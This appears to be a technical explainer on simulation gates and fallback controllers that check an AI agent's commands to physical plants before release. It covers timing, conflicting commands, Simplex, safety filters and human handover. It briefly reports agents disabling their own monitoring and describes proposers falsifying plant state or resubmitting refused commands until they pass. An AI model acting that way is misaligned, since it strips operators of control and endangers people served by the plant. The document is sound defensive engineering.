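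In the gate that D'Agati and colleagues built, each sender lists the conditions that its command depends on. When a sender left out the condition that the production line was running, the gate released its restart commands even after an operator had paused the line. The operator can prevent this by giving a type of command mandatory conditions that senders cannot remove. Changing those conditions can require an operator's access token.

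The proposer must not be able to falsify the state either, since a false reading of 4.0 metres would make the 30-minute stop look safe. D'Agati and colleagues' prototype does not yet verify the identity of programs that write to its state store, though they consider this verification necessary for real use. Proposers editing their own checks is a practical concern, since ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

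### The plant moves during the check

Suppose one pump is already off and the water level in the tank is falling by 0.036 metres per minute. When the level is 3.00 metres, a proposer asks to keep the pump off for 25 minutes from the moment of release. The rollout ends at 2.10 metres, so the command passes. But if the check takes two minutes, the level drops by 0.072 metres before the 25 minutes begin and ends at 2.028 metres. If an operator then takes another minute to confirm, the level ends at 1.992 metres, which breaks the rule even though the simulator and the check were both correct.

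If the delay is known in advance, the gate can simulate the plant without the command for those three minutes and then apply the command in the simulation. If the delay is unpredictable, the gate needs a limit on the command's age. D'Agati and colleagues set one maximum age for when the gate checks the command and another for when it releases it. They also allow for clocks that disagree. With a limit of 60 seconds and clocks that may differ by up to two seconds, the gate should accept a measured age of at most 58 seconds.

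The gate should count the age from the measurement, not from the approval. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) make this point in *Approved Too Late* about language models that approve actions in self-adjusting computer systems. A measurement may already be old when the check begins.

Shraga and colleagues also propose a way to set the age limit. They divide the distance between the latest reading and its threshold by the average recent rate of change to estimate how long the reading will stay on the safe side. They tested the method in five simulated computer systems, with a delay of eight simulation steps between approval and use. The share of correct approvals that had become wrong by the time of use was 3.4% to 24.7% without the method and 0% to 1.8% with it. In the one system where they also measured performance, a fixed age limit lowered the average score from −960 to −1,200, while the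 adjustable limit left it at −960.

The formula needs to change for a gate that has a simulator. The tank's latest reading is 1.00 metre above the limit, so at 0.036 metres per minute the approval would last 27.8 minutes. This is far too long, because the pump stop itself will use up 0.90 metres of that margin. The gate should instead use the robustness of the rollout, which is 0.10 metres and gives 2.8 minutes. This is still only an estimate, because the level will fall much faster than its recent average if a water main bursts. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness and do not present their limit as a guarantee.

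The effect of delay depends on the plant. D'Agati and colleagues used the event log of a factory that makes many different parts to measure how often a machine's situation changed between a decision and its execution. With a one-minute delay, it changed for fewer than 1% of decisions, except those made at the moment the machine became idle. With a one-hour delay, it changed for between 5% and 43%, depending on how the factory scheduled its work. The few seconds a simulation takes may therefore matter less than a long wait for someone's approval.

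### A second check at release

A gate can catch many of these changes by checking again just before it sends the command. For example, *Darpan* (Wang and Buyya, 2026), a system that assigns computing jobs to networked machines, simulates several possible assignments from one snapshot, then tests the chosen one against the latest state before sending it.

Their experiment also shows that simulating more options slows the decision, and that more choices become invalid during the delay. With one option, a decision took 20 milliseconds, and 10% of the choices were invalid by the time Darpan was ready to send them. With 32 options, it took 618 milliseconds, and 97% were invalid. Wang and Buyya made the chosen machines fail at a rate of five per second, far faster than most plants change. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in 20 milliseconds and 95% in 618, so the delay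 alone explains almost all of the result.

Darpan's second check is quick because it only tests whether the machine is still available and has enough capacity. Repeating a full rollout would take time, during which the plant's state would keep changing. A gate for the tank could instead turn its forecast into a condition on the present state, which it can test almost instantly. A 25-minute stop lowers the level by 0.90 metres, so the stop is safe if the level is at least 2.90 metres at release, provided that the inflow and consumption are no worse than the simulation assumed.

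Where the second check runs also matters. A gate usually works from a copy of the plant's data, which lags slightly behind the controller's own data. D'Agati and colleagues paused an emulated production line just after a sender had submitted a command to restart it. Of 1,100 commands, 567 took effect on the paused line when the last check used the copy, but none did when the controller checked the line's state in the same cycle that carried out the command. The researchers timed the pauses to fall within 200 milliseconds of the command, so the 567 failures are not an estimate of how often this would happen in a factory.

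A condition can also become false and then true again. If the operator pauses the line and restarts it before the command arrives, the line is running when the controller checks it. In 285 of 1,000 such trials, a controller that checked only the current state carried out the command. To prevent this, the controller can keep a version number that increases with every change, and refuse a command if the number differs from the one the gate read. With this check, the controller refused the command in all 1,000 trials.

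But the version number must not cover too much. When it also covered three unrelated signals that each changed 100 times a second, the system blocked every valid command. A tank's level changes with almost every reading, so its version number should increase only when the level crosses the 2.90-metre threshold.

### Two safe commands that are unsafe together

Suppose the tank is steady at 3.0 metres and two proposers send commands at the same time. One command is the 25-minute pump stop, which would lower the level to 2.10 metres. The other would send 0.01 cubic metres per second to a neighbouring reservoir for 25 minutes, which would lower the tank's level by 0.30 metres, to 2.70. If the gate simulates each command from the same snapshot, both pass, even though together they would lower the level to 1.80 metres.

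The simplest remedy is to decide on one command at a time and include each released command in the next snapshot. The gate would release the pump stop, simulate the transfer with the pump off, and refuse the transfer. If one proposer submits several changes at once, the gate can simulate them together. OperAItor does this for plans of up to three commands.

Handling one command at a time can be slow, so Darpan uses reservations. When it approves a job, it sets aside capacity on the chosen machine before the job appears in the measured state, so two jobs that each fit on their own cannot overload the machine together. For the tank, the pump stop would reserve 0.90 of the available 1.00 metre, leaving too little for the transfer. This works because the two losses add up. It would not work for opening power lines, because the effect of opening one depends on which others are already open, so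 the gate has to simulate the combination.

Darpan also has an arbiter, which chooses the highest-priority command when several conflict over the same target, and D'Agati and colleagues' gate has a similar rule. Neither rule would catch the conflict in the tank example, because the commands address different targets, a pump and a valve, which are linked only by the water.

### Emergency protection

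The protective system must be able to act without waiting for the gate. A simulation takes time, the gate may be out of service, and the simulator may be least accurate in the unusual conditions that require a shutdown. In OperAItor, when the reactor reaches 4.00 bar, the protective system stops the heating and opens the hydrogen vent fully. It uses its own measurements and overrides any command the gate has released.

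Delay can also make a refusal useless. *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a 2026 literature review, notes that correctly blocking a command is not enough if the block arrives after the machine is committed to the movement.

D'Agati and colleagues' gate releases a stop command from an operator or supervisory program if the message is correctly formed, without checking conditions or the command's age. Emergency stops bypass the gate and go through separate safety equipment. AuthGuard-R authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping motion or returning to a marked safe position, and limits each one to certain situations.

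A stop also has to cancel earlier commands that are still waiting to be released. In 330 trials, D'Agati and colleagues sent a stop shortly after a restart command, while the restart was still waiting for its last check. The gate released the restart after the stop in 238 of them. After they added a rule that a stop invalidates every earlier command for the same equipment, the gate did not release the restart after the stop in any of 330 trials.

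Engineers in a process plant have to decide carefully which commands to exempt. Stopping a conveyor usually makes it safer, but stopping the tank's pump drains the tank, and stopping a cooling pump could overheat a reactor. The exemption should therefore depend on what the command does to the plant, not on the word "stop". In D'Agati and colleagues' design, the operator assigns each type of command to a category, and the sender cannot change the assignment.

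### Recording the decision

A useful record lets someone repeat the decision later. It should contain the command and its proposer, the snapshot and its time, the versions of the simulator and the rules, the horizon, the robustness of each rule, and the decision with its reasons. Shraga and colleagues add that an approval should include its expiry time and what happens then. For a refusal, Rafy's gate lists the violated rules in a form that other software can read. An operator or agent can learn much more from "Line 7 would exceed its rating" than from "refused".

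Rafy also makes it hard to alter the records unnoticed. Each record has a hash, a short code calculated from that record and the previous hash, so changing an old record changes its hash and every later one. An intruder with full access could recalculate all the hashes, so someone has to keep a recent hash where the intruder cannot reach it. The hashes cannot show whether a sensor reading was already wrong when the gate recorded it.

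The gate should log each command before sending it. If it crashes between the two steps, the log will contain a command that was never sent, which is easier to deal with than a valve that moved without any record. One of the two release methods from D'Agati and colleagues works in this order, except that stop commands skip the log to avoid delay.

The system also records a command's release and its effect separately. It counts a command as carried out only when the actuator or its controller reports back, and until then it marks the effect "unknown". This affects the next decision, because a snapshot that shows the pump as restarted will produce the wrong rollout if the pump hasn't restarted.

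## What happens when a command is refused?

A refused command does not reach the actuators, but the plant keeps changing. Suppose one of the tank's pumps fails and the level starts falling by 0.036 metres per minute, as in the earlier pump stops. An agent proposes starting the standby pump at full speed, and the gate refuses because the rollout shows too much pressure in the water main. The refusal may be correct, but if nobody does anything else, a tank that began at 3.0 metres will reach its two-metre limit in 27.8 minutes. In a chemical plant, a failed pump that nobody compensates for can end in a trip, in which the protective system shuts the plant down.

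Refusing a command and doing nothing else is usually safe when the plant is steady, but it may be the worst option available when a fault is developing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed. They divide a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a scheme for replacing the proposed action with the safe one. They argue that guardrails for language models typically have only the monitor.

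A gate can respond to a failed check in four main ways. It can keep the last setting, return the reasons for the refusal and wait for another proposal, change the command until it passes, or hand control to a trusted controller or a person. Many designs combine these, accepting new proposals until time runs out and then handing over control.

### Keeping the last setting

If the gate refuses the 30-minute pump stop, the pumps keep running, the inflow keeps matching consumption, and the level stays at 3.0 metres. No further action is needed, because the plant was steady before the proposal arrived.

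"The last setting" can mean either the last setpoint or the last valve position. If the gate holds the setpoint, the regulatory controller keeps adjusting the inlet valve to maintain the level, but if the gate holds the valve position, the level falls as soon as consumption rises.

The last setting may also be safe only for a limited time. Suppose the gate releases a command to stop the pump on the assumption that a restart command will follow 25 minutes later. If the gate then refuses the restart because its sensor data are out of date, holding the last setting keeps the pump stopped. A safer design treats "stop for 25 minutes, then restart" as one command, and a local controller restarts the pump without another message from the proposer or the gate.

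### Returning the reasons

If a system reports why a command failed, the proposer can suggest a better one. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, using language-model agents to handle faults in simulated process plants. One agent plans a route from the faulty state back to normal operation, and another turns the route into commands. After a simulation, a deterministic check either approves the commands or returns a list of what failed, such as a limit that the run crossed or an actuator that would have to move too fast. The system adds this list to the prompt of whichever agent made the mistake. If the agents don't produce a safe plan within a set time, the plant's safety system takes over.

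The time available for recovery depends on the plant. In the simulated mixing plant that Vyas and colleagues used, recovery took an average of 33 seconds with one small language model and 41 with another. A tank with 20 minutes to spare leaves time for many such recoveries, but an overloaded power line might fail before one attempt finishes. The number of attempts also needs a limit, because each one is another chance for a simulator error to let an unsafe command through.

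The gate can also suggest a command that would pass. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) describes software that runs alongside a system and recommends which actions to take next. It adjusts its recommendations to whatever happens, even if no one follows them, like a car's navigation system after a missed turn. The paper contrasts this with enforcement, in which software suppresses or alters a system's outputs. A gate could do some of each by refusing the 30-minute stop and adding that a 27-minute stop would pass.

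### Changing the command

The gate could instead shorten the stop to 27 minutes and release the command. This takes no extra time and does not depend on the proposer learning from its mistakes. It works best for quantities that can vary smoothly, such as a flow or a setpoint. It works less well for a circuit breaker, which is either open or closed, so the only alternative to opening it is to leave it closed.

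A small change can also defeat the purpose of the command. Perhaps the proposer wanted the pump off for 30 minutes so that a technician could work on it. Restarting it after 27 minutes could injure the technician. A lock on the pump's power supply should prevent the injury, but then the pump would fail to restart and the tank would drain. The gate should therefore notify the proposer of every change, and engineers should mark some commands as ones that the gate may refuse but not alter.

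### Handing over to a trusted controller

The standard design for a handover is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed at Carnegie Mellon University with software upgrades in mind (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by the same three researchers, explains that commercial components keep a system affordable, but their vendors continually release new versions, some of which inevitably have bugs. Simplex lets engineers install new components while the system is running. Crenshaw (2008) describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

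In this design, a decision module chooses which of two controllers runs the plant. The advanced controller performs better, but nobody can verify it, so the design also includes a baseline controller that engineers have verified is safe. In a plant with a simulation gate, the AI agent corresponds to the advanced controller and the gate to the decision module.

The decision depends on a distinction that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as follows:

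- A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety rule and operating limit.
- An admissible state is recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from there, keeps the plant in recoverable states from then on.

Some admissible states are not recoverable, because physical systems take time to respond. A car one metre from a wall has not hit anything, but at 100 kilometres per hour it cannot brake in time. The decision module must therefore switch before the plant leaves the recoverable set, even if no rule is close to being broken. To allow for the time between decisions, engineers commonly calculate how far the state can move in one time step and shrink the recoverable set by that amount. The module then switches to the baseline controller whenever the state is outside the smaller set.

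### The tank's point of no return

In most of the examples so far, the tank's pump restarts instantly. If a restart takes five minutes, the tank loses another 5 × 0.036 = 0.18 metres, so with the pump off, the level is recoverable only at 2.18 metres or above. Starting from 3.0 metres, the level falls to 2.18 metres after 22.8 minutes, and the restart must begin by then.

| Restart begins at minute | Level then (m) | Lowest level (m) |
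|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| 22.8 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| 27.8 | 2.00 | 1.82 |

If the decision module waits until the level reaches two metres, it will act five minutes too late. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting the plant's course.

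The tank also shows why the switching condition must allow for the time step. Suppose the decision module checks once a minute and switches when the level is below 2.18 metres. At minute 22 the level is 2.208 metres, so it does nothing. At minute 23 the level is 2.172 metres, so it starts the pump, but the level still falls to 1.992 metres, eight millimetres below the limit. The level can fall by 0.036 metres between checks, so the threshold should be 2.216 metres. The module then switches at minute 22, and the lowest level is 2.028 metres.

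### Switching back, and failures that Simplex does not cover

In the traditional form of Simplex, according to Smolka and Stoller (2019), the baseline controller stays in charge after a switch. One bad proposal could then end the agent's control until an engineer resets the system. But if control returns immediately, the agent may stop the pump again as soon as it has restarted, and the pump would cycle on and off near the threshold. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time, a minimum period under the baseline controller that lets the system settle before the advanced controller resumes. For the tank, control could sensibly return to the agent once the level has risen to, say, 2.5 metres.

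The original design also protects only against faults in the advanced controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the baseline controller and decision module must run correctly in every control cycle, and a fault in the operating system could crash either of them. A fallback that shares a computer with the gate may therefore fail at the same time as the gate.

Physical failures are harder to plan for. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that such a failure can change how the plant behaves, so a baseline controller designed for the healthy plant no longer works. If the pump has broken down and its replacement takes ten minutes to start, the lowest recoverable level rises from 2.18 to 2.36 metres. If there is no replacement, the fallback of restarting the pump can't save the tank at any level. The gate should therefore compute the deadline from the equipment that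 works now.

### The predictive safety filter

Simplex, as described so far, needs the recoverable set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid this requirement with a predictive safety filter, which searches for a new recovery plan at every time step. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but note it would work equally well for a human driver's inputs.

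At each step the proposer supplies an input, u_L. The filter then chooses a plan of N inputs, u₀ to u_N−1, by solving this problem:

```
minimise    the distance between u_L and u₀

subject to  x₀ = the present state
            x_i+1 = f(x_i, u_i)         for i = 0 … N−1
            x_i in X  and  u_i in U     for i = 0 … N−1
            (x_i, u_i) in Z             for i = 0 … N−1
            x_N in S
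```

Here f is the simulator, and x₁ to x_N are the states it predicts. X contains the states that satisfy the safety rules, and U contains the inputs that the actuators can deliver. Z contains the combinations of state and input for which engineers trust the model. The last line requires the plan to end in S, the terminal safe set.

If some plan that begins with the proposed input meets all the conditions, the distance is zero and the input passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest input that begins such a plan. In both cases, it sends only u₀ to the plant and solves the problem again at the next step. It computes the rest of the plan to confirm that the plant can be kept safe after u₀.

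The terminal safe set, S, is a set of states for which engineers already have a safe controller. Once the plant is in S, this terminal controller must keep the state in X and the input in U indefinitely. S can be much smaller than the full set of recoverable states. For the tank, S could be every state in which the pumps are running and the level is between 2.0 and 4.5 metres, with a terminal controller that keeps inflow equal to consumption.

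### Why the horizon needs a terminal condition

Suppose a proposer asks to stop the pump with no end time. A 25-minute simulation ends at 2.10 metres, so the command passes. But the pump is still off and needs five minutes to restart, so the final state is admissible but not recoverable.

Repeating the check every minute helps only if the horizon is longer than the recovery time. With a 25-minute horizon, the rollout at minute 3 extends to minute 28 and shows the violation, which leaves almost 20 minutes to begin the restart. With a four-minute horizon, the violation does not appear until minute 24, after the point of no return, and the level falls to 1.956 metres even if the pump is restarted immediately.

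The terminal condition requires each plan to include the recovery. In one example, plans have ten one-minute steps and the proposer always proposes keeping the pump off. At minute 21, the filter finds a plan that leaves the pump off for one more minute, restarts it over the next five, and then holds the level at 2.028 metres, so the pump stays off. At minute 22, the level falls to 1.992 metres or lower in every plan that begins with another minute off. The filter therefore overrides the proposer and begins the restart, and the lowest level is again 2.028 metres.

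With the terminal condition, a horizon that is too short causes false refusals instead of the false acceptances it caused before. One minute off and five minutes of restarting take six steps, so a filter with a five-step horizon would block the pump stop even when the tank was full.

### Why a safe plan now leaves one at the next step

The guarantee comes from reusing the old plan. Suppose the model is exact and the filter has found, at one time step, a plan of N inputs that meets every condition.

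1. The filter sends the first input. The plant moves to the state that the plan predicted, which is in X.
2. The other N − 1 inputs lead from that state to S without breaking a rule, because they are the rest of the same plan.
3. At the next step, the problem therefore has at least one solution with a horizon of N − 1.
4. The filter first looks for a new plan of the full length N. If it finds one, the argument starts again from there. If it does not, it solves the problem with a horizon of N − 1, then N − 2 at the following step, and so on.
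5. If the filter finds no full-length plan for N steps in a row, the shrinking plan has run out and the plant has arrived in S. The terminal controller takes over and keeps it safe.

The shortening in step 4 is necessary because Wabersich and Zeilinger require the terminal controller to keep the plant in X, but not necessarily in S. A plant that reaches S might leave it without breaking a rule, so adding a step to the old plan might not produce a plan that ends in S. For the tank, the terminal controller does keep the plant in S, so the filter can always extend the old plan by a minute of matching consumption, and a full-length plan always exists.

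The argument also depends on a plan existing at the start. If somebody switches on the filter when the pump is off and the level is 2.10 metres, no sequence of inputs meets the conditions.

A gate for supervisory commands can use the same idea without solving an optimisation problem. It simulates the proposed command followed by the fallback, and releases the command only if the whole run obeys the rules and ends in S. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) divides such a fallback into a recovery policy, which tries to bring the system to a safe resting point, and an invariant policy, which keeps it there. The recovery policy can be any program, even one trained by trial and error, because the gate refuses the command if the simulated recovery fails. For an open-ended pump stop, the gate could grant permission one minute at a time, with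 the local controller restarting the pump unless the gate renews it.

### When the prediction is slightly wrong

If the model is not exact, the plant does not land precisely where the plan predicted, and the rest of the old plan may no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger deal with this by tightening the limits for later steps of the plan. At step i, they reduce each limit by the fraction

ε_i = ε × (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ)

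The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly control can correct a deviation from the plan, with smaller values meaning quicker correction. The designer chooses ε, which sets how much the limits tighten. For every choice of ε, there is provably a level of model error the filter can tolerate. If the error stays below that level with a given probability, and the first problem has a solution, the plant stays within its limits for all time with at least that probability.

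The test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging straight down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without going past 185. The model began with a little data from near the bottom. The terminal safe set was a slow swing within 30 degrees of the bottom, where the safe fallback was a terminal controller that applied no force. With ρ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 20 steps, the limits on the final state were 38% tighter than without the allowance. With the filter, the learning program got the pendulum upright after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, with no violations; without it, the program broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

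The filter can still fail to find a valid plan if an error is larger than it allows for. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem for this case, in which a plan may break the limits but incurs a penalty for doing so. This problem always has a solution, and following it brings the plant back towards states where the original filter works. For example, if the tank is at 2.15 metres with its pump off, the original problem has no solution, but the second has one in which the level dips to 1.97 metres and then rises again.

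### Can engineers compute safe sets for a large plant?

The main objection to both methods is that they depend on sets that are hard to compute. A simple way to find the recoverable states is to divide each quantity into 100 values and test every combination. One tank level gives 100 cases, but ten quantities give 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion. *Safe operation region estimation and certification* acknowledges that classical methods for computing these sets offer strong guarantees but work poorly on systems with many dimensions and often rely on idealised models. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that Simplex's ability to switch well is limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

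Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that the filter can start from a region around a steady state, or one that experts already know to be safe, instead of the largest possible safe set. The filter then also counts a state as safe if it finds a valid plan leading from there to the region. It can refuse commands unnecessarily, because it treats a recoverable state as unsafe if it cannot find a route within the planning horizon. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) objects that when a filter relies on a backup policy, the safe region depends on that policy and the horizon length, and no formula describes it. This makes it hard for designers to predict how cautious the filter will be.

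That paper favours computing a set directly. For linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, efficient methods can find a safe set shaped like an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of the plant's quantities. Many plants behave almost linearly near their normal operating point, but a serious fault can take them far from it, just when they most need a fallback.

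Another approach is to test only the plant's current state instead of mapping all safe states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought. One puts most of the effort into verifying the backup controller and the switching logic beforehand, while the other makes no assumptions about the backup controller. Both can provide formal guarantees. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* mentions versions of Simplex that check candidate command sequences at runtime and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

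This last approach suits a simulation gate best, because the gate already has a simulator and there are usually a few seconds to run it. It needs only one run of the command and fallback together, however many quantities the plant has, but that run must end in a known safe state. Many process plants have one. A distillation column, for example, can return all its product to itself while operators fix a problem elsewhere. A power grid can't idle this way, because generation has to match consumption every second, so its terminal set must consist of operating states that the grid's automatic controls can maintain.

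Machine learning may also help to estimate the safe set. Pandya and colleagues define the largest possible one through a value function, which for each state gives

V = the highest value, over all possible policies, of the smallest future distance from failure

V is the best robustness that any future sequence of commands can still achieve, and a state is safe if V is zero or more. For the tank with its pump off, V is the level minus 2.18 metres. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate V and choose recovery actions in simulated driving and online shopping, where it outperformed methods that only flag and block. But the estimate doesn't guarantee safety. If it is slightly too high near the boundary, the system could release commands that it should refuse.

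### Independence of the protective system

All these fallbacks rely on software that may fail, so a plant still needs its safety instrumented system. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires the ordinary control system to be separate from the safety instrumented system, and independent enough not to compromise it, unless engineers build the control system to the same standard. If the failure of a sensor or valve could both cause a dangerous situation and disable the protection against it, the two systems may share that device only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

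The easiest mistake to make with a simulation gate is to have it share sensors with the protective system. If both use the same level sensor and it sticks at 3.0 metres, the gate will approve pump stops while the tank drains, and the protective system will not react. Separate sensors, logic and final valves prevent a single fault from defeating both. Separation also keeps the protective system simple, which Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum treat as a reason for separation in its own right in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

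The protective system is a poor everyday fallback, even though it is independent, because a shutdown might leave a town without water. The design by Vyas and colleagues hands control to the protective system when its agents run out of time. That is better than waiting, but it uses the plant's last automatic defence to handle a planning failure. An intermediate fallback, such as a simple controller that restarts the pump, would keep the protective system in reserve.

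### Handing over to a person

An operator can use information that neither the simulator nor the rules contain, such as a phone call from a technician at the pump. But people need time to understand a situation they weren't controlling. If the operator needs ten minutes to respond, the tank's alarm has to sound by minute 12.8, when the level is still about 2.54 metres and nothing looks wrong. The design also has to specify what happens if nobody answers. In Addington's veto scheme, a medium-risk action goes ahead if nobody responds. After a refusal, the system should instead start the fallback, which for the tank means restarting the pump by minute 22.8.

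*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers government advice on such handovers for the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and partners from several other countries. It recommends that every process using AI have a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control. It also recommends that operators set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, and that their safety and emergency procedures cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it.

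The guidance also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Under this advice, an agent can still propose commands to a deterministic gate, but it should not decide whether its own refused command was safe after all. CISA adds that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. Manual control is therefore a usable fallback only if operators still practise it.

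*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026), covers AI agents in general. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends configurations that fail safe by default, with agents stopping and referring uncertain cases to human reviewers. It also recommends that people be able to interrupt a running task, that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that agents be unable to override their constraints.

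"Stop and escalate" works well for an agent that edits records, because the records do not change while it waits. In a plant, water can keep leaving a tank after the agent stops. The same document recommends rollback, which means returning the system to an earlier version known to behave well, but this does not replace the lost water. For physical equipment, stopping the agent needs to trigger the reversion to ordinary automation that the 2025 guidance describes.

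ASD's ACSC also recommends reviewing first the cases in which a guardrail acted or a person denied an action. For a gate, this means somebody should read the refusals, because a cluster of them may indicate agent error, an attack, or a simulator that no longer matches the plant. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze propose using accumulated evidence to decide how much authority to grant automation, which would first give advice, then act under supervision, and only then act alone. They also keep the model's pace well below the speed at which the machine can react, which leaves time for a handover.

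Neither set of guidance specifies a response time or how to calculate a point of no return, and the 2025 document states that following it is voluntary. Each plant's engineers still have to work out how long the plant can safely wait and what should happen when that time runs out.

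## Is one simulated run enough?

In the earlier examples, the 25-minute pump stop passed with ten centimetres to spare because consumers in the rollout drew exactly 0.05 cubic metres per second throughout. Suppose they could draw anything from 0.045 to 0.055. At 0.055, the tank loses 0.042 metres per minute instead of 0.036, and the level drops below two metres after 23.8 minutes, before the pump restarts.

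A rollout covers a single future, but consumption, weather, equipment faults and other people's decisions can all vary. A gate can cover more futures in several ways, which differ in what a pass proves and how much computing they take.

### Chosen worst cases

The simplest way is to simulate the worst conditions engineers consider possible. For the tank, these are easy to identify because higher consumption leaves less water at every later moment. The table gives the lowest water level during the half hour for pump stops of three different lengths.

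| Length of stop | Consumption 0.045 | Consumption 0.050 | Consumption 0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 2.34 m | 2.21 m | 2.03 m |
| 25 minutes | 2.25 m | 2.10 m | 1.92 m |
| 27 minutes | 2.19 m | 2.03 m | 1.85 m |

In the last column the level keeps falling slowly after the restart, because the inflow of 0.05 is less than the consumption of 0.055. Only the 22-minute stop passes in all three columns. For this tank, the one run at 0.055 proves that the stop is safe for every pattern of consumption within the range, provided the simulator is right.

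A second rule can have a different worst case. Abate and colleagues describe a water network benchmark from the 2025 ARCH competition in which two pump stations and a water tower supply the same consumers. When consumption is low, the surplus flows into the tower and the pumps have to push harder. The worst case for the water level is therefore the highest consumption, but for a limit on pump pressure it is the lowest.

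In a large network, the worst case can be hard to identify even for one rule. Suppose a power line joins two towns that each have a power station. The line carries the most power when demand is low in one town and high in the other. When demand peaks in both towns, each may use all its own power and the line may carry almost nothing. With 20 uncertain demands, there are over a million combinations of high and low, and the worst case may lie between the extremes if automatic equipment switches at a demand in between. Grid operators usually simulate the loss of each major component in turn, which covers single faults but not every pattern of demand.

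### Random sampling

A gate can instead sample the uncertain conditions at random many times, simulate the command under each sample, and refuse the command if any run breaks a rule. The gate needs more runs to establish a smaller failure probability.

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn run breaks a rule. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% or more, this is at most 0.99ⁿ. To bring it down to 5%, n has to satisfy:

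```
0.99^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07
```

If 299 runs produce no violation, they support a failure probability below 1% at 95% confidence. A command with a failure probability of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty, but this does not mean that a command that passed has a 95% chance of being safe. The number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure probability limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs and a limit of one in a million takes about three million.

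The number of runs needed does not depend on how many quantities are uncertain, which is the main advantage of sampling for a large network. If each run takes one second, 299 runs take about five minutes on one processor, or a few seconds on a hundred.

But 1% is a weak guarantee for a gate that makes many decisions. If it releases 20 commands a day and each has a failure probability just under 1%, the plant could break a rule about every five days. A proposer can also resubmit a refused command, and if the gate draws new samples each time, a command with a 1% failure probability is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. Reusing the same samples prevents this. The test also refuses some fairly safe commands, including about a quarter of those with a 0.1% failure probability.

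The sampled conditions also have to match reality, including how they vary together. Suppose consumption changes every five minutes, and each new value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.045 and 0.055, regardless of the previous ones. The 25-minute stop then breaks the rule in about 0.9% of runs, because high and low periods mostly cancel out. Suppose instead that consumption is equally likely to be anywhere in the same range but stays constant for the whole half hour, as it might on a hot afternoon. The stop then breaks the rule in 22% of runs. A gate that sampled a new value every five minutes would badly underestimate the risk in a town where consumption stays constant for the half hour.

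Real consumption records help, but there may not be enough of them. For their water network, Abate and colleagues use 88 days of measurements, taken every 15 minutes, from a Danish utility with 3,700 consumers. They scale these to a laboratory tower that must hold between 28 and 155 litres, where the lower limit represents a reserve for emergencies such as firefighting. Their forecast is the average consumption for each 15-minute interval, and it differs most noticeably from actual consumption at the peaks. A gate that drew 299 samples from these 88 days would have to reuse days. Even if the days were independent of each other, 88 days without a violation would support a failure probability below about 3.3%, not 1%. The competition introduced this benchmark without results from any tool, so it does not yet show which method works best for a water tower.

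Its sewage benchmark results show that sampling takes longer as failures become rarer. With the smallest storage tank, the event of interest had a probability of about one in 800, and modes, a simulation tool, estimated it to within 10% in one second. With the largest tank, the probability was about one in a million, and the same estimate took 865 seconds. Another tool, hpnmg, calculated each probability directly in under 0.2 seconds, but this was possible because the model contained only one random quantity.

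Sampling can also miss rare failures. In a benchmark of two self-driving cars changing lanes, plain sampling found no collisions in three settings where a more selective method estimated between 0.5 and 7.6 per million. Such methods copy the runs that come closest to a collision and continue from there, so more of the computing goes to dangerous situations.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification searches for conditions that break a rule. It uses robustness as a guide, changing the conditions after each run to lower the next run's robustness.

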